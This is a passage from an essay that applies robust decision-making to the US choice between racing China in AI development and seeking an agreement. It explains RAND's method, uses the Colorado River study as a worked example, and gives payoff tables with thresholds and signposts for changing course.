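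The counts also depend on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. Splitting the case of low risk and *v* = 0.3 into two, with *v* at 0.3 and 0.35, would give racing one more approval at a threshold of 0.50, while seeking agreement would gain none. The minimax choice would not change, because the largest regrets would stay the same. Four cases picked by hand are too few for such a count to mean much, and a fairer count would have to cover many combinations of the risks, the value of a Chinese-led future and the chances of a deal.

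## Robust decision-making applied to the choice of leader

In robust decision-making (RDM), an analyst tests each policy in hundreds or thousands of cases instead of four, and looks for what the cases where it fails have in common. This shows what someone would have to believe to prefer each policy, which may be more useful than a single recommendation when people are unlikely to agree on probabilities.

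### How the method works

Lempert and colleagues developed RDM at RAND. They begin by sorting a problem into four parts, which they label XLRM:

- *uncertainties* (X): facts outside the decision-maker's control, such as how hard AI is to control;
- *policy levers* (L): actions the decision-maker can take, such as racing or seeking agreement;
- *relationships* (R): the equations or computer model that connect actions and facts to results;
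- *measures* (M): the standards by which the people involved judge the results.

A computer calculates how each policy does under many combinations of uncertain conditions. The analyst looks for the conditions in which a policy does badly, designs a new policy to deal with them, and tests the new one. A policy is robust if people with different values would judge that it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of cases.

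They demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. They first tried 16 policies that reduced pollution per unit of output at a fixed extra rate. All of them failed badly in many futures. The mild ones did too little where the environment was fragile, and the drastic ones cost too much where the problem would have largely gone away without them. A policy with a pollution target did better, but failed where meeting the target was very expensive. They then added a "safety valve", which relaxed the target whenever meeting it cost more than 1% of GDP. This version failed in only 51 of 2,278 scenarios.

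They brought in probabilities only at this point. They calculated that someone should choose the best competitor over the safety valve only if each of the 51 bad scenarios was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. If each was ten times as likely, the 51 scenarios would have a combined probability of about 19%, compared with 2% if all scenarios were equally likely. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is closer to 2% or 19%.

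### A real case on the Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision-making in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. They combined many patterns of river flow with six forecasts of demand and two ways of running the reservoirs to produce 23,508 possible futures. One of their main tests was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, would stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

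Existing management failed in many of these futures. For the states on the lower river, the dangerous conditions were an average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year together with an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The states could prepare for those conditions without first agreeing on how likely they were.

The analysts then tested plans that changed with events. In the simulations, a manager watched the levels of two reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years. Whenever these fell below set limits, the manager started the next project on a list that included desalination, water reuse and conservation. In futures with declining supply, the two plans that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year, and even they were not enough in some of the driest futures. Follow-up work suggested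 that if the chance of a severe decline reached about 30%, the region would probably need more drastic measures, such as water markets and new pricing.

The river's planners had records of past flows and a detailed model of how the reservoirs work. Nobody has anything comparable for superintelligence, so an RDM study of AI could show which assumptions matter but would give much less evidence about which are realistic.

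### What has been done for AI

No one appears to have done a full RDM study of which country or company should lead in AI. Some people have proposed models that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios for AI governance, but published work has mostly used the general approach without running the scenarios.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends RDM because organisations that disagree about the level of risk can still disclose what they would do in particular scenarios. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. The paper proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what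 they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates policies that make sense whenever AGI arrives from those that depend on the date. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. The review also recommends supporting American AI research and infrastructure regardless of the date. That policy may be robust to uncertainty about timing, but not necessarily to uncertainty about whether racing is dangerous, so a full study would have to vary both.

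Other strategists also plan for several futures. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* considers how easily China could catch up and whether it is racing. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China, without judging whether or when AGI will arrive. But a few scenarios can't show how often a policy would fail across all the combinations of conditions that lie between them.

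### What someone must believe to favour racing

The payoff model from the minimax regret example is simple enough for a small version of RDM. The chance of winning a race stays at 70%, but the chance *q* that seeking agreement produces a joint project can now vary. With *d* and *e* again as the loss-of-control risks in a race and under an unhurried China, the two policies tie when a Chinese-led future is worth:

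$$v^* = \frac{0.665(1-d) - 0.98q}{(1-q)(1-e) - 0.3(1-d)}$$

Racing is better than seeking agreement if the Chinese-led future is worth less than *v\**, and worse if that future is worth more. The low risks (10% in a race and 5% without one) and the high risks (40% and 25%) are the same as before.

| Chance of agreement | Both risks low | Both risks high | Only the race is high-risk | Only an unhurried China is high-risk |
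|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.19 |
| 40% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.15 |

If agreement has a 20% chance and both risks are low, anyone who values a Chinese-led future below 0.82 should favour racing. Many people who prefer an American lead would value it lower than that. If both risks are high, the threshold falls to 0.48, less than half the value of a joint project. With a 40% chance of agreement and high risks, racing makes sense only for someone who thinks a Chinese-led future would be hardly better than extinction. Bessent's remark implies a value of about 0, so anyone who shares that view should favour racing in every case in the table.

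The last column describes someone who thinks that American developers would be careful even in a race and that Chinese developers would be careless even without one. The thresholds are above 1, so this person should race unless a Chinese-led future would be better than a joint project. Beliefs about how careful each country's laboratories are can therefore matter more than beliefs about its government.

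Someone who thinks high and low risks are equally likely should use a threshold of about 0.67 with a 20% chance of agreement, and about 0.37 with a 40% chance. The thresholds also depend on the American lead. With a 20% chance of agreement, a 90% chance of winning the race raises the first two thresholds to 0.86 and 0.59, and an even race lowers them to 0.75 and 0.30.

The same equation gives the minimum chance of success at which seeking agreement is the better choice. For someone who values a Chinese-led future at 0.6, that minimum is 46% when risks are low and 11% when they are high. Evidence that AI is hard to control therefore makes a deal worth seeking even if it is unlikely to succeed.

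### Where each policy fails

The next table shows how often each policy fails across 360 cases. The cases are all the combinations of ten values of a Chinese-led future (from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1), three chances of agreement (10%, 20% and 40%), three chances of winning a race (50%, 70% and 90%), and the two levels of each risk. A policy fails if its expected value is more than 0.1 below the other's.

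| Risk in a race | Risk under an unhurried China | Racing fails | Seeking agreement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0 of 90 | 51 of 90 |
| 10% | 25% | 0 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
| 40% | 5% | 46 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
| 40% | 25% | 31 of 90 | 23 of 90 |
| All cases | | 77 of 360 | 163 of 360 |

Racing never fails when the risk in a race is 10%. Most of its failures occur when that risk is 40% and a Chinese-led future is worth at least 0.6; it fails in 58 of those 72 cases. Seeking agreement fails most often when a race is fairly safe and a Chinese-led future is worth 0.5 or less. It fails in 93 of those 108 cases.

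One revision is to make the plan depend on the risk. The government tests how hard advanced AI is to control, then races if the risk is low and seeks agreement if it is high. If the test results are always right and arrive before the government has to commit, this plan fails in only 39 cases. Most of these failures occur when the chance of agreement is low, so seeking agreement only when that chance is at least 20% reduces the failures to 31.

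### Signposts for changing course

In an adaptive plan, a signpost is something to watch that would give the government a reason to change its policy. For loss-of-control risk, the government could watch whether AI systems disobey instructions in tests and in real use, and whether fixes still work on more capable models. One sign that an agreement is possible would be the United States and China both accepting inspections of large data centres. To judge the chance of winning a race, the government could track how many months apart American and Chinese models are.

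The value of a Chinese-led future is a poor signpost because nobody can observe that future before choosing. News about how the Chinese government treats its citizens or its neighbours is relevant, but people with different values will draw different conclusions from it.

A signpost also has to be reliable. If the tests in the simpler plan give the wrong answer one time in five, the expected number of failures rises from 39 to about 71, which is hardly better than the 77 from always racing. If they are wrong more than about 23% of the time, always racing fails less often. The government should still consider weak evidence about danger, but it shouldn't base such a large decision on one test.

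Sarma and colleagues give two examples of concrete triggers for revising plans that assume AGI is far away. One is AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and the other is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. In September, Amodei reported that AI was speeding up its own development, so a government that had adopted the second trigger in April might already have needed to check whether it had been met.

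However, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such triggers as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

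Mengesha favours a stronger commitment, in which organisations in the registry could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Without bonds, breaking a promise has little consequence, and companies have reasons to keep their promises vague to leave more room to bargain. Mengesha also points to experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was. An agreed signpost might help two countries cooperate even if neither knew exactly where the danger began.

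Both arguments have some force, and the best arrangement probably depends on how easily the step can be undone. Pausing the training of one model for a month is easy to undo, so an automatic trigger would do limited harm if it went off by mistake. Abandoning a race is much harder to undo, so the trigger could instead start a review with a deadline. False alarms would still be a problem, because people who had paused several times for nothing would want to relax the rules.

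### Steps that are hard to reverse

An adaptive plan works only if the government can still change policy when the evidence arrives. Suppose it races, learns that AI is hard to control and starts negotiating before anything goes badly wrong, but by then the chance of an agreement has fallen from 20% to 10%. If a Chinese-led future is worth 0.85, changing course yields 0.67, compared with 0.71 for seeking agreement from the start and 0.55 for continuing to race.

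Suppose the government holds back first, learns that AI is easy to control and then races with a 50% chance of leading instead of 70%. If a Chinese-led future is worth 0.3, the late start gives an expected value of 0.56 instead of 0.68. On these invented numbers, losing the lead does more harm than losing some of the other side's trust.

That comparison assumes that the race does no permanent damage. If the race also made China careless, so that the risk under a Chinese lead stayed at 40% after the United States stopped racing, changing course would yield only 0.56, hardly more than continuing. A country's lead can shrink while it waits, but racing may also give developers habits that are hard to change. Some steps can't be undone at all, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to copy.

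*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. It points out that laws are hard to change once a country has committed to them, and that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. It supports spending heavily on this preparation even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money, because the possible benefits are so large.

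The case for building expertise early is strong, because expertise helps whether AI proves easy or hard to control. The argument about waste is weaker, because it could justify almost any precaution. Delaying regulation also does not keep every option open if a company could lose control of its AI in the meantime. Winter and Bullock accept that rules may become necessary once serious dangers appear, but a government would still have to notice those dangers in time.

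A country could also reduce what it loses by coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict, and draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the payoff model, this kind of protection would raise the value of a Chinese-led future for Americans. If it raised that value from 0.3 to 0.5, a government that faced high risks and a 20% chance of agreement would have a slight reason to negotiate instead of racing. Protection would also help if the United States raced and lost.

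### Whose ranges and whose model

An analyst can reverse the result of this count by changing the range of values given to a Chinese-led future. Across all 360 cases, racing fails less than half as often as seeking agreement, but in 60% of those cases a Chinese-led future is worth 0.5 or less, simply because the list runs in equal steps from 0 to 0.9. If the list runs only from 0.6 to 0.9, racing fails in 58 of 144 cases and seeking agreement in 31. An official can similarly change a minimax choice by adding an extreme estimate.

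RDM doesn't prevent this, but publishing every case makes it easier to notice. Critics can rerun the count with their own ranges and see which change reversed the result. Reporting the conditions under which each policy fails also helps, because those conditions don't depend on how many cases of each kind the analyst includes. In this model, for example, racing does badly if a race is dangerous and China would govern fairly well.

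Deep uncertainty alone doesn't favour either side. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that lasting uncertainty about AI and its military uses makes the pursuit of dominance risky and favours cooperation. That holds where a race is dangerous, but in other cases uncertainty about China's intentions or about whether a deal would work makes holding back risky too.

The choice of model matters as much as the ranges. This model leaves out a war, a seizure of power in the United States and the benefits of getting advanced AI sooner. It also treats the chance of agreement as independent of American policy. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that American decisions, such as export controls, help determine how hard it is for China to catch up and whether it races. In XLRM terms, some of the uncertainties depend on the policy levers, so a serious study would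 need to model how China responds, because running more cases without that response would not correct the error.

Lempert and colleagues tried to find such gaps by asking others at RAND to invent surprises that might defeat the safety valve. They suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic and a generation that lived in virtual worlds and cared about nothing familiar to its ancestors. When the team added each surprise to the model, the safety valve still did fairly well. An AI study could ask people who favour racing to attack a plan for agreement, and people who fear racing to attack a plan for winning. Chinese experts should also take part, because Americans may misjudge what would make China race or stop.

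As in robust satisficing, an analyst with a good model must still decide how much weight to give each case. In RDM, the analyst does this only after finding the few conditions that matter. In the choice between racing and seeking agreement, the main condition is whether the risks are high or low. The table gives the probability of high risks at which seeking agreement becomes better than racing, assuming a 70% chance of winning a race.

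| Value of a Chinese-led future | 20% chance of agreement | 40% chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | never | 46% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 40% | better at any probability |
| 0.8 | 7% | better at any probability |

Two officials can disagree about the risk and still make the same choice. Suppose both value a Chinese-led future at 0.6 and give an agreement a 20% chance. If one puts the chance of high risks at 30% and the other at 60%, both should race. If negotiators raised the chance of agreement to 40%, neither should race. But an official who valued a Chinese-led future at 0.4 and put the chance of high risks at 30% would still race.
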